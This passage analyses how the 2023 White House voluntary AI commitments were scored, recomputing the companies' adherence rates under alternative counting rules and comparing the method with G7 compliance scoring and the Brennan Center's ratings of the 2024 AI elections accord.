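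To earn the point for risk areas, a company had to cover all five areas on the White House list. Google lost the point over tool use, which the list groups with control of physical systems. Microsoft lost it over self-replication, and Amazon and Meta lacked evidence on both. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it. In explaining Anthropic's point, the researchers mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use. They credit Anthropic with evaluations of autonomous replication in another row. If they had given a fifth of a point for each area, several of the zeros would have been high marks.

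**Model weight security.** Ten companies scored zero on all three indicators, and Palantir received full marks by default. The abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this type, which is correct if Palantir's score is also counted as zero. Among companies that develop frontier models, only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

The criteria required measures that specifically protect weights. Cohere limits access to its cloud infrastructure, and Inflection limits access to data and code, but neither company mentioned weights. IBM and Nvidia sell relevant security services but do not clearly state that they use them when training their own models. The researchers applied this test unevenly. They denied Anthropic the point for limiting access because its policy did not specify weights, but gave Google the point for a general rule limiting access to necessary staff.

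The researchers accept that full openness about security could weaken it. They argue that, since at least one company met each of the three indicators, the others could still disclose more. This argument is persuasive for the insider-threat programme, since confirming that one exists gives a thief little help.

The researchers found the low score for rewarding outside testers especially surprising. A company that offers a bounty wants people to know about it, so secrecy is a much weaker excuse here. Cohere scored zero because it published too little about its invitation-only programme for outsiders to judge it. Apple also scored zero, because it had extended its bounty to the computing system that runs its AI but not to the AI itself.

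**Marking AI-generated content.** The researchers attribute the high score to companies that had nothing to mark. The eight companies that generate sound or pictures still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other type of commitment. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. Having that standard probably made this commitment easier to keep. Apple scored zero on all four indicators. It had announced that it would label AI-generated pictures in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so.

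**Societal risk research.** Twelve companies earned one point for publishing safety research. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering a trust and safety team. Google's team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's has the authority to block malicious users. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Microsoft's responsible AI council and Cohere's Responsibility Council did not count as empowered trust and safety teams. Some of the 14 companies that missed this point may therefore have done so because of how they name and organise their staff.

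**Society's greatest challenges.** No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. The White House text lists AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact", and the researchers required a lasting initiative that covered all four. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no credit for it because its description covered only capabilities. Microsoft had also produced a series with the comedian Trevor Noah, which the researchers treated as a single event. If the researchers had not required all four topics, at least one company would probably have passed.

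The criteria for the research and development point excluded work that a company does mainly for profit. Amazon supplies businesses that use AI to develop drugs and save energy, but it scored zero because these services are commercial. Palantir earned the point for a partnership with Tree Energy Solutions that uses its software for the transition to green energy. The published explanations do not make clear why Palantir's work counts as public benefit and Amazon's does not.

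Wang and colleagues compare their results with a July 2024 MIT Technology Review article by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, published one year after the first companies signed. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The researchers say their findings largely agree with hers. The match is weaker for red-teaming and public reporting. Heikkilä found more evidence of progress on red-teaming than on public reporting, whereas in the researchers' scoring the same seven companies earned 57 percent of the red-teaming points and 76 percent of the reporting points.

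### Which companies scored highest

OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic followed with 80 percent, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. IBM scored 53 percent, Nvidia and Salesforce 50 each, Palantir 47, Cohere 43 and Scale AI 40. Adobe, Inflection and Stability scored 37 percent each. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the count closed, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

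The top six companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. Membership itself earned each of them two points for information sharing, or about seven percentage points, which explains only a small part of the gap.

Early signatories also did better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the commitments better fit the first group's business practices. The two patterns largely overlap, because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection also signed early but scored below the September average, which suggests that the date of signing mattered less than the kind of company.

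### Limits and recommendations

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no marks lose information. A company that meets four-fifths of an indicator gets the same mark as one that does nothing. The researchers released their marks and sources partly so that others could apply different criteria.

They also acknowledge that the companies promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, so a company may have kept the other seven without documenting it. Some relevant information may not be the company's to release, for example when it involves other companies or a government. The search could also have missed documents, since companies take pages down or bury them deep in their websites. The researchers still consider public documents a fair basis for judging public promises, especially as the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

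The researchers' first recommendation is to make commitments precise. Each should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. For instance, the White House text does not specify how much red-teaming is enough. They suggest putting such details in an appendix so that the main text stays readable for the public.

They also recommend tailoring commitments to individual companies or to their roles in the supply chain. All 16 signatories accepted essentially the same list, although some mostly build on other firms' models and have few model weights of their own to protect. They point to a better example from 2024, when the White House secured commitments against image-based sexual abuse. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platforms. With tailored commitments, scorers would also no longer have to guess which duties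 apply to Palantir or Scale AI.

The third recommendation is public verification. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing, describing what they did for each commitment. At least eight signatories had published some account of their conduct, but the researchers did not always accept these accounts. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but only non-public information earned that point. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI systems.

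The researchers want such reports to clarify whether companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments. Their own scores cannot show this, because they gave credit for some work that began before the companies signed. They gave Meta two points for society's greatest challenges based on 2022 posts about a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and a free course in deep learning. Salesforce got its point for protecting children based on a page from 2019, four years before it signed.

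## How far do the White House figures move when the counting rules change?

Using only the marks that Wang and colleagues published, a scorer could report that the companies kept 13 percent of their White House commitments, or 77 percent. The published average is 53 percent. The result depends on how much each mark counts, which cases are in the denominator, and how much of a commitment a company has to meet. The recalculations below start from the published total of 256 points in 480 cases and are not the researchers' own unless the text says otherwise.

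### Five marks that differ between versions

The reported average differs between versions of the paper. Wang and colleagues give 52 percent in the abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference; 53 percent in the abstract of a longer version; and 54 percent in the abstract in the proceedings of the AI ethics conference.

Most of the difference comes from five marks. In the longer version, the individual marks add up to 251 points, or 52.3 percent. In the proceedings, Wang and colleagues report 53.3 percent, which corresponds to 256 points. Palantir received three of the five extra points by default for model weight security. The other two, for sharing information with other companies, went to Salesforce and Scale AI. An average of 54 percent would need at least 257 points, so neither set of marks supports it.

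Scale AI's extra point looks like a mistake. According to the written explanation, the company should not receive it, because its partnerships are commercial and do not mainly serve safety. Removing the point lowers the total to 255 points, which still rounds to 53 percent, and lowers information sharing from 53 to 52 percent.

Palantir's three points matter more, because so few companies earned any for securing model weights. They explain why the abstracts give 17 percent for this type while the results section of the proceedings gives 23. There are three ways to treat a company that, as far as the researchers know, develops no frontier models:

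- Count its three cases as failures: 8 ÷ 48 = 17 percent.
- Count them as successes: 11 ÷ 48 = 23 percent.
- Leave them out: 8 ÷ 45 = 18 percent.

The third fits the definition of an adherence rate best, because Palantir had no occasion to keep or break the commitment. The proceedings version mixes the first two. Its average of 23 percent includes Palantir's points, but Wang and colleagues also list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero.

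The company scores contain similar errors. The text of the proceedings version gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7 percent each, or 11 points. But the average it reports for the companies that signed in September 2023, 44.6 percent, is correct only if Palantir has 14 points and Scale AI has 12. In the longer version, Microsoft has 83.3 percent in the text but 73 in the table. None of these errors changes the order of the commitment types, but it is safer to quote figures from the marks than from the abstract.

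### Equal weight for marks or for commitments

The 53 percent average gives every mark the same weight, so public reporting makes up 23 percent of the total and rewards for outside testers make up 7 percent.

The alternative is to average the scores of the eight commitments:

(92.2 + 64.3 + 54.7 + 53.1 + 35.4 + 35.4 + 34.4 + 22.9) ÷ 8 = 49 percent

Wang and colleagues get 48 percent by this method with the 251 points of the longer version. The result is below 53 percent mainly because public reporting, which has the second-highest score, loses almost half its weight, and rewards for outside testers, which have the second-lowest score, gain weight.

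Some companies change places. Microsoft moves ahead of Google, 74 percent to 72, because it earned full marks on the short commitment about outside testers. Nvidia drops from 50 to 42 percent because six of its 15 points came from public reporting.

Neither method weights commitments by how much they matter for safety. Giving each commitment an eighth of the total counts protecting model weights as much as supporting AI education, which few people would choose. The separate rates for each type avoid this problem because readers can weight the rates themselves.

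### Credit for having nothing to mark

The eight companies with no sound or pictures to mark are Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. To remove the vacuous satisfaction, a scorer subtracts their 32 default points from both parts of the fraction:

marking AI-generated content: (59 − 32) ÷ (64 − 32) = 27 ÷ 32 = 84 percent

all types: (256 − 32) ÷ (480 − 32) = 224 ÷ 448 = 50 percent

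Wang and colleagues report 83.9 percent for the companies with AI-generated content to mark. That figure equals 26 ÷ 31, which also excludes Amazon's point for audio, another point given by default. Removing Amazon's point and Palantir's three as well gives an overall rate of 220 ÷ 444, or 49.5 percent. Counting the eight companies' cases as failures instead would give 42 percent for marking AI-generated content, but it would penalize those companies for not watermarking images they never made.

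The effect on individual companies can be much larger. Half of Palantir's 14 points are default points. Without them it has 7 out of 23, or 30 percent, and falls from tenth place to fourteenth. Adobe, which does have an image generator and earned its four points by marking the output, rises from joint thirteenth to joint tenth, although its score stays the same.

Default points also make the gap between large developers and the rest look smaller. Companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose six members took the top six places, received 31 of the 36 points. Removing the defaults for Palantir and for companies with nothing to mark leaves the members' average at 74 percent but lowers the other ten companies' average from 41 to 34 percent.

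Wang and colleagues did not give credit for every inapplicable indicator. One indicator is whether a company added its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme. Inflection had no existing programme, but they gave it a zero. It earned the other point for this commitment by setting up a new programme. Giving Inflection credit for the inapplicable indicator, as they did for companies without image generators, would raise the score for rewarding outside testers from 34 to 38 percent, above the score for red-teaming.

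### Indicators that every company met, or none did

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum through the same government-run consortium. Without that indicator, the score for information sharing falls from 53 percent to 37.5:

(34 − 16) ÷ (64 − 16) = 18 ÷ 48 = 37.5 percent

Whether to remove the point for joining a forum depends on the purpose of the rate. A measure of kept promises should include it, because the companies promised to join a forum and did. But 16 companies belonging to the same consortium is weak evidence that any of them passes on warnings about dangerous models. The lower figure, which excludes the point, is more suitable for readers who want to know whether they do.

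The same rule should then apply to the other types. Every company also earned the point for reporting capabilities, and removing it lowers the public reporting score from 64 percent to 58 percent (56 of 96 points). No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, and removing it raises the score for society's greatest challenges from 35 percent to 53 percent (17 of 32 points), well above the score for information sharing.

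These changes mostly cancel out in the overall rate, which becomes 224 ÷ 432, or 52 percent. The average therefore doesn't show that two commitment types have traded places.

### The six largest developers

Several signatories mostly build on other firms' models, so one could argue that the fairest test covers only the main developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum roughly match that group.

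Every type scores higher for these six, but by uneven amounts. Rewards for outside testers rise from 34 percent to 9 ÷ 12, or 75 percent, red-teaming from 35 to 67 percent, and information sharing from 53 to 83 percent. Model weight security rises to 8 ÷ 18, or 44 percent, and is still last. All six members had at least one programme that rewards outside testers, compared with two of the other ten companies (Adobe and Inflection). The low overall score for these rewards, which surprised the researchers, therefore comes mostly from smaller signatories.

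Outside the Forum, only Palantir earned any points for securing model weights, and it earned them by default. Some of the other nine companies may protect their weights well without writing about it. But the 23 percent that readers see as an industry average combines Forum members, who averaged 44 percent, with a group that has no documented compliance.

These six companies have the highest scores, so choosing them after seeing the results guarantees higher rates. Grouping companies by signing date is less open to this objection. The seven that signed in July 2023 are the six members plus Inflection, and they score 71 percent for rewards to outside testers, 57 percent for red-teaming and 38 percent for model weight security. These rates are a little lower than those for the six alone, and weight security is still last.

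Companies could earn points for information sharing through membership alone, but they had to describe actual programmes to earn points for red-teaming and rewards for outside testers. The increase in information sharing is therefore weaker evidence of how companies behaved than the increases in the other two types.

### All of a commitment or any of it

The largest change comes from scoring whole commitments instead of indicators. Sixteen companies and eight commitments make 128 cases. If a commitment counts as kept only when the company earns every point for it, companies kept their commitments in 24 cases, or 19 percent. Nine of those 24 rest entirely on default points. Leaving them out gives 15 of 119, or 13 percent.

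If one point is enough to count a commitment as kept, companies kept 98 of the 128 commitments, or 77 percent. Without default points, the figure is 75 percent. Both rules are crude, but people use versions of them in ordinary speech. A critic may say that a company broke its promise on red-teaming because it skipped one risk area, and the company may reply that it has done red-teaming for years.

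Requiring full marks lowers the figures most for commitments with many indicators. Only Anthropic earned all seven points for public reporting, so that type falls from 64 to 6 percent. Three companies earned both points for rewarding outside testers, which puts that type second, at 19 percent. If a company had an 80 percent chance of meeting each indicator, independently of the others, it would earn full marks 64 percent of the time on a two-part commitment and 21 percent on a seven-part one.

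The table compares these rules. Every column after the first excludes the points that Palantir and the companies with nothing to mark received by default. "Varied indicators" excludes the three indicators that either every company met or no company met. The last two columns show the share of companies that earned every point for a commitment and the share that earned at least one.

| Commitment type | Published | No default points | Varied indicators | Forum members | Other ten | Every point | At least one |
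|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 84% | 84% | 100% | 58% | 75% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 64% | 58% | 81% | 54% | 6% | 100% |
| Societal risk research | 55% | 55% | 55% | 75% | 43% | 6% | 100% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 53% | 38% | 83% | 35% | 13% | 100% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 35% | 35% | 67% | 17% | 13% | 63% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 35% | 53% | 50% | 27% | 0% | 69% |
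| Rewards for outside testers | 34% | 34% | 34% | 75% | 10% | 19% | 50% |
| Model weight security | 23% | 18% | 18% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| All types | 53% | 50% | 48% | 74% | 34% | 13% | 75% |

For the ten companies outside the Forum, the 58 percent figure for marking AI-generated content is based on only three of them. Adobe scored four points, Stability three and Apple none.

### How much depends on the scorers

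All of these recalculations accept the marks as they are. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6 percent, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

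Wang and colleagues do not report how often each scorer said yes. If both did so at the final rate of 53.3 percent, they would both say yes by chance in 0.533 × 0.533 of the cases and both say no in 0.467 × 0.467, which adds up to 0.502. Then:

kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The researchers call their agreement substantial, but on the most common scale for describing kappa, 0.51 is "moderate" and "substantial" begins at 0.61. The 0.51 figure assumes that both scorers were equally generous, but kappa would rise only to about 0.54 if one of them had said yes in all 117 disputed cases.

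Agreement may have been lower on the cases that required judgement. Noticing that a company has no image generator is easy, so the scorers may well have agreed on all 36 default cases. If they did, they agreed on 327 of the other 444 (74 percent), and kappa falls to 0.47.

The 117 disputed cases make up 24 percent of the total. If the same scorer had been stricter in all of them, the two scorers' overall averages would have differed by 24 percentage points. Disagreements usually go both ways, so the real gap was probably much smaller. The researchers report agreement only for all cases combined, so readers can't tell whether the disputes were concentrated in vague commitments such as societal risk research.

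Discussion among all four researchers will have removed some errors, and the published reasons let others check the result. But the researchers used one set of criteria, and other criteria can change a type's score more than most of the counting rules do. In red-teaming, for example, four companies earned the point for outside experts only by joining a public event, and without those points the score is 13 ÷ 48, or 27 percent. A lenient scorer could keep those four points and also credit the six companies that reported some internal red-teaming but did not earn the point, as well as IBM, Inflection and Salesforce, which mentioned outside testers without describing their work. The score would then be 26 ÷ 48, or 54 percent.

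Small differences between types mean little, because one mark is worth two percentage points in a type with three indicators and three points in the type with two. The published scores for red-teaming, society's greatest challenges and rewards for outside testers are within about one percentage point of each other, so a single changed mark would reorder them.

### Which rankings survive

The last table shows whether ten rankings that a reader might take from the published scores hold under other counting rules. For commitment types, these are the rules in every column of the previous table after the first. For companies, they are that table's rules for default points, indicators and whole commitments, plus the average that weights the eight commitments equally. A ranking survives if no rule reverses it, although some rules produce ties.

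| Ranking in the published scores | Survives? | Closest result or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight security has the lowest score | Yes | Ties with society's greatest challenges at zero when every point is required |
| Forum members score higher than the other ten on each type | Yes | Some ties when whole commitments are scored |
| Apple has the lowest company score | Yes | Ties with eight others at zero when every point is required |
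| Information sharing is ahead of red-teaming | Yes, narrowly | Leads by one mark on varied indicators; ties when every point is required |
| Marking AI-generated content has the highest score | No | Three types reach 100 percent when one point is enough |
| Public reporting is second | No | Information sharing passes it among Forum members |
| Red-teaming is level with society's greatest challenges | No | 35 against 53 percent on varied indicators; 67 against 50 among Forum members |
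| Red-teaming is ahead of rewards for outside testers | No | 67 against 75 percent among Forum members |
| OpenAI has the highest company score | No | Anthropic earned every point on 4 of 7 applicable commitments, OpenAI on 4 of 8 |
| Google is ahead of Microsoft | No | 72 against 74 percent when each commitment has equal weight |

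## How are partial and undocumented compliance scored?

Some scorers split a partly kept promise into parts and mark each one yes or no. Others give it a middle grade or a letter grade, or count it as broken. When they find no evidence either way, most scorers give the promise the same mark as a broken one.

Google's score for red-teaming depends heavily on the method. The White House text lists five areas of risk, and Wang and colleagues found Google's tests lacking in only one, tool use. Scoring each area yes or no would give Google 80 percent. A single middle grade for partial compliance would give it 50 percent, the same as a company that tested for only one area. Google received zero, because the researchers had made the five areas a single indicator that required all of them. Even when a scorer splits a promise into parts, each part is still scored all or nothing.

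An all-or-nothing rule makes sense when the parts of a commitment only work together. A company that guards its model weights on one server and leaves a copy open on another has protected very little. The rule makes less sense for a public report that is supposed to cover seven topics, since readers can still use a report that covers six.

Letter grades suit questions of quality, such as how good a company's safety framework is. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website that follows the Seoul promises, uses them. But grades are hard to turn into a rate, because the same grade can correspond to different percentages. A C is worth 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, on the scale American universities use for averages, while many American schools give a C for exam marks in the 70s.

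### The G7 Research Group's three-point scale

The G7 Research Group, a team in Toronto that checks G7 summit promises, scores each member on each commitment. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, −1 for complete or nearly complete failure or for acting against the commitment, and 0 for anything in between.

The Global Governance Program's manual describes two main situations that warrant a 0, the middle grade. One is a "work in progress", which a government has launched but not finished by the next summit. The other is an "inability to commit", where something outside the executive branch stands in the way. A government whose constitution forbids the promised action also gets a 0. The grade therefore covers governments that are late, that did only part of what they promised, and that were never able to do it.

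Because few readers are used to a scale from −1 to +1, the researchers convert their averages:

percentage = (score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A score of 0, for partial compliance, converts to 50 percent. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average of +0.61, or 80 percent, for the 2025 summit in Canada. The eight members, including the European Union, received 160 marks on 20 commitments: 106 of +1 (full compliance), 45 of 0 (partial compliance) and nine of −1 (non-compliance). They complied fully in 66 percent of cases and at least partly in 94 percent, so the 80 percent average is not the share of promises kept. The two commitments on adopting AI, one for small businesses and one for energy systems, each scored 88 percent, because six members complied fully and two partly.

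Those 20 commitments were chosen from 148. Under the manual, researchers choose mainly for importance and balance, but they may also consider whether members can comply within a year and whether reliable information is available. Both considerations probably raise the average and reduce the number of undocumented cases. A scorer who assesses all eight White House commitments, including the vague ones, cannot select for either.

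Several of the manual's coding rules answer questions that also arise with AI companies:

- If "and" joins several parts of a commitment, the parts generally count equally. If a list follows "including", the named items generally count for more. The analyst has to state how many parts earn a +1 and justify the choice.
- Analysts judge a member's actions together, and a single action rarely settles the score.
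- Actions taken before the summit generally don't count. The main exception is a promise that a member has already fulfilled completely, such as ratifying a treaty. The member then gets +1 as long as it doesn't withdraw.

The rule on earlier actions would have lowered some of the White House scores, which include points for work that Meta and Salesforce did before they signed.

In March 2026 the manual added a weighting for ambition. A commitment is highly ambitious if its verb means doing more than before, as "adopt" and "build" do, and has low ambition if it only continues or reaffirms something. The weighting halves the score of a low-ambition commitment. At an interim count, the 20 commitments from the 2025 summit averaged 75 percent, and the weighting reduced this to 61 percent. The idea is useful for AI pledges, since companies often promise what they already do. But the weighting also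 accounts for most of a gap that the manual calls a paradox, in which members complied 78 percent with ambitious commitments and "only 35%" with the others. The second figure was 70 percent before it was halved.

### The elections accord and the Brennan Center's ratings

In AI, the most detailed use of a middle grade is the Brennan Center's study of a pledge on elections that companies announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The pledge covers AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories, including large AI developers such as Google and OpenAI, social media platforms such as TikTok and X, and companies less directly involved, such as the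 chip designer Arm.

All 27 signatories agreed to the same eight commitments. They promised to develop technology to counter deceptive election content, assess their models for the risk of producing it, try to detect it on their platforms, and deal with what they found. They also promised to work with the rest of the industry, be transparent with the public, engage with civil society and experts, and help the public recognise such content.

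A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each company on each commitment. The ratings are based on what companies reported on three occasions. In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask the signatories what they had done. In September 2024, progress updates appeared on the accord's website. In December 2024, the Brennan Center emailed all 27 companies, and 12 answered.

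The Brennan Center's method appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), defines four ratings. "Met" required specific actions covering the breadth of the commitment, which in practice meant most of the examples listed in the accord. "Partly met" was for reports with too little detail or breadth. "Not met" was for companies that sent no report or whose report left the commitment out. "Not applicable" was for commitments that a company could not reasonably fulfil with its products, or that it said did not apply to it. The raters were stricter where the accord's wording was binding and more lenient where it only suggested actions, with phrases such as "this might include".

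The raters accepted companies' statements as true without checking them against outside sources. They read pages that companies linked to but did not search for anything a company had not mentioned.

About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, which matches 22 of 26 because Warner's office never contacted the 27th, the advertising technology company Zefr. The study says that fewer than half filed a progress update, but its tables contain updates from 14 of the 27. On average, companies addressed 66.4 percent of the commitments across the three occasions, and 75 percent in their letters to Warner. These averages seem to leave out companies that sent nothing. Among the 22 companies that answered Warner, 121 of 160 applicable cases, or 76 percent, were at least partly met. Including the companies that didn't answer would lower that to 64 percent.

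### The accord's results by commitment type

The Brennan Center combined the ratings from the three occasions into a composite by taking each company's best rating for each commitment. It published these composite ratings by company. The table below counts them by commitment type and converts the counts to rates. The rates exclude cases marked "not applicable", and the last three columns count a partly met commitment as 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

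| Commitment type | Met | Partly met | Not met or no information | Not applicable | Partial = 0 | Partial = ½ | Partial = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology against deceptive content | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Assessing models for election risks | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 29% | 38% | 48% |
| Detecting deceptive content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 48% | 66% | 84% |
| Dealing with detected content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 50% | 66% | 82% |
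| Working with the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Transparency to the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 26% | 43% | 61% |
| Engaging civil society and experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 37% | 56% | 74% |
| Public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| All types | 75 | 59 | 62 | 20 | 38% | 53% | 68% |

How much a partial rating counts changes the overall rate by 30 percentage points and also changes the ranking. Transparency ranks last if partial compliance counts for nothing, but assessing models ranks last under the other two rules. Engaging civil society and raising public awareness both score 37 percent in the strict column but are 22 points apart in the lenient one, because companies tended either to describe their public education work well or to leave it out.

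Detecting deceptive content and dealing with it have the two highest rates under every rule. Many signatories already moderated content on their platforms, so part of this work was routine for them. Google and OpenAI are the only companies with eight "met" ratings. If a company had to meet every applicable commitment in full, two of the 27 would pass.

A "partly met" rating often reflects how a company wrote its report. Google mentioned support for media literacy in one general sentence of its progress update and received "partly met" for public awareness. Its letter to Warner described election information panels on several services, €25 million for media literacy and support for a fact-checking fund, and was rated "met". X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation and received "partly met" for detection, though it did not name any detection technology. Wang and colleagues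 would probably have given no credit for such a general claim, because they wanted documents that described what a company did.

The raters were not always consistent. Amazon (2025) answered the December email by describing its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for deception by models. The reply does not mention elections, yet it raised Amazon's rating for assessing election risks from "partly met" to "met". Meta had reported extensive red-teaming in its progress update but stayed at "partly met" because it gave no examples about elections. The Brennan Center does not report testing how often two raters would agree.

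Taking the best of three ratings is reasonable, since a company shouldn't have to repeat itself each time someone asks, but it means an extra report can raise a company's score and never lower it. If partial compliance earns half marks, the overall score is 49 percent on the letters to Warner alone and 53 percent on the composite. Frequent reporting did not guarantee a high score. LG AI Research, a South Korean developer, reported on all three occasions and earned no "met" ratings. Snap wrote only to Warner and ended with four "met" and four "partly met".

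### Is silence a breach?

According to the Brennan Center's appendix, 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report, and the rest to companies whose reports left a commitment out. This figure counts the three reporting rounds separately and matches the tables, at 220 of 336 ratings, if GitHub is counted as having filed no report in the last round. The share is much smaller in the composite, where Zefr and the data storage company NetApp, the only companies that never reported anything, account for 16 of the 62 "not met" ratings, or 26 percent. The other 46 belong to companies that filed at least one report but said nothing about the commitment, or nothing that the raters credited.

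Hardly any of the 62 ratings rest on evidence that a company did the opposite of what it promised. The closest to an admission came from the security company Trend Micro, which told Warner that it had not created resources specifically for independent media and civil society organisations. Even that does not show that it never engaged with them. The tables shorten the rating's full name, "Commitment not met or no information provided", to "Commitment not met", which sounds like a finding about what the company did.

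OpenAI was twice rated "not met" on risk assessment of its existing models because neither its letter to Warner nor its progress update covered it. The rating became "met" after OpenAI answered the December email by describing a network of outside red-teamers and tests by two independent organisations. OpenAI had been using outside testers since before GPT-4's release in 2023, so its earlier ratings reflected its letters more than its conduct. Microsoft never supplied the missing information and kept its "not met", although Wang and colleagues gave it a point for red-teaming by its own staff. Those tests may not have covered elections, but they make it less likely that Microsoft did nothing.

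Inflection ignored the first two requests and would have had eight "not met" ratings if it had not answered the third, from the Brennan Center. That reply earned it one "met" and six "partly met". The company said, for example, that it did internal red-teaming, for which Wang and colleagues had not found sufficient public evidence. So asking a company can reveal claims that a search of its documents misses.

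Wang and colleagues searched companies' documents, while the Brennan Center asked companies questions and accepted their answers. Both studies relied on the companies' own accounts, so neither would have caught a company that described a safeguard it didn't have. Both also gave the lowest available mark to a company that provided no information.

The Toronto manual has conflicting rules for cases where analysts find no evidence. Under its main text, an analyst who has exhausted all sources must list them and give −1, the score for a government that broke its promise or acted against it. Under the template at the back, analysts leave out cases without data. HIV Policy Lab's *Codebook*, which scores countries on whether they have adopted HIV policies in line with international standards, avoids the problem by labeling missing data separately from policies that are adopted, partly adopted or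 not adopted.

How much silence says about a company's conduct depends on how likely it is that a company would have spoken up if it had kept the promise. Suppose that *q* is the chance that it kept the promise, judged before looking for evidence, and *d* is the chance that a company that keeps such a promise tells the public. If companies that break the promise never claim to have kept it, then:

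chance it was kept, given silence = *q*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

If *q* is 50 percent and a company says nothing about a promise, the chance that it kept the promise depends on *d*. For a bug bounty, which works only if outsiders know about it, *d* might be 90 percent, and silence lowers the chance to 9 percent. For a programme to detect insider threats, *d* might be 20 percent, and silence lowers it only to 44 percent. These inputs are invented, but for any plausible values, silence is good evidence that a company has no bug bounty and only weak evidence that it has neglected internal security.

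### The case for secrecy and the duty to show

Companies can fairly object to being marked down for silence about security. A detailed account of who can access the model weights would help a thief, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its weights and tells nobody has kept the security commitment as written, so counting its silence as a breach would add a duty it never accepted.

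However, the companies made their promises in public and immediately received credit for them. The Brennan Center complains that the elections accord let many signatories take that credit without having to account for what they did next. Wang and colleagues add that one of the White House commitments' three stated goals was to increase public trust, which companies can hardly do if nobody can see whether they acted. Scoring silence as compliance would also give companies with weak security an incentive to say nothing.

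A company can also give a partial account of what it does. In the section of its reply to the Brennan Center on protecting model weights, printed in the same file as Amazon's reply, Google mentions a security framework, an initiative on cyber defence and a new industry coalition. It does not say whether it has an insider-threat programme, though it could confirm this without describing the programme.

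The argument that companies have a duty to show their compliance is strongest when the commitment itself requires disclosure. The elections accord includes transparency to the public, so a signatory that told the public nothing about its work broke that commitment, regardless of what it did about the other seven commitments. The same goes for the commitment to public reporting in the White House text. For other types of commitment, "undocumented" is the accurate label. A scorer who thinks companies owe the public an account can report the share of undocumented cases as a separate criticism.

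### Putting bounds on the rate

A scorer who doesn't want to guess about undocumented cases can give the lowest and highest rates that the evidence allows:

lowest rate = cases documented as kept ÷ all cases

highest rate = (all cases − cases shown to be broken) ÷ all cases

Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 48 possible points for model weight security. For the other 37, they found too little evidence of compliance but did not show that any promise was broken. The share of promises kept could therefore be anywhere from 23 percent (11 ÷ 48) to 100 percent (48 ÷ 48). Leaving out Palantir's three default points lowers the minimum to 18 percent. The study supports the statement that AI companies documented keeping 23 percent of their promises on weight security, but not that 23 percent is the share they kept.

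The upper figure is a weak measure of the companies' compliance, because their own documents are unlikely to reveal a breach. The formula would give an upper limit of 100 percent for all eight commitment types. Dropping undocumented cases from the denominator would not solve the problem, for the same reason. It would leave 11 kept out of 11, and a perfect score for every type in which anyone earned a point.

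For public reporting, the range is far narrower than the formula implies. The companies promised to publish, so if a careful search finds no published safety test results, the company most likely published none. The score of 64 percent is therefore close to a real adherence rate, apart from documents the search missed and disputes over the criteria. This is a reason to be cautious about comparing it with the 23 percent score for weight security, which reflects what companies disclosed rather than what they did.

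In the elections accord, the range of possible compliance scores differs by type of commitment. If partial ratings count as half a mark and "not met" ratings count first as broken and then as kept, the score for assessing models for election risks ranges from 38 to 90 percent, and the score for public awareness from 44 to 93 percent. The range for detecting deceptive content is narrower, from 66 to 82 percent, because few companies were silent about it. The ranges for all eight types overlap, so the ratings can't establish that companies kept one type more often than another, though they do show which commitments companies were most ready to report on.

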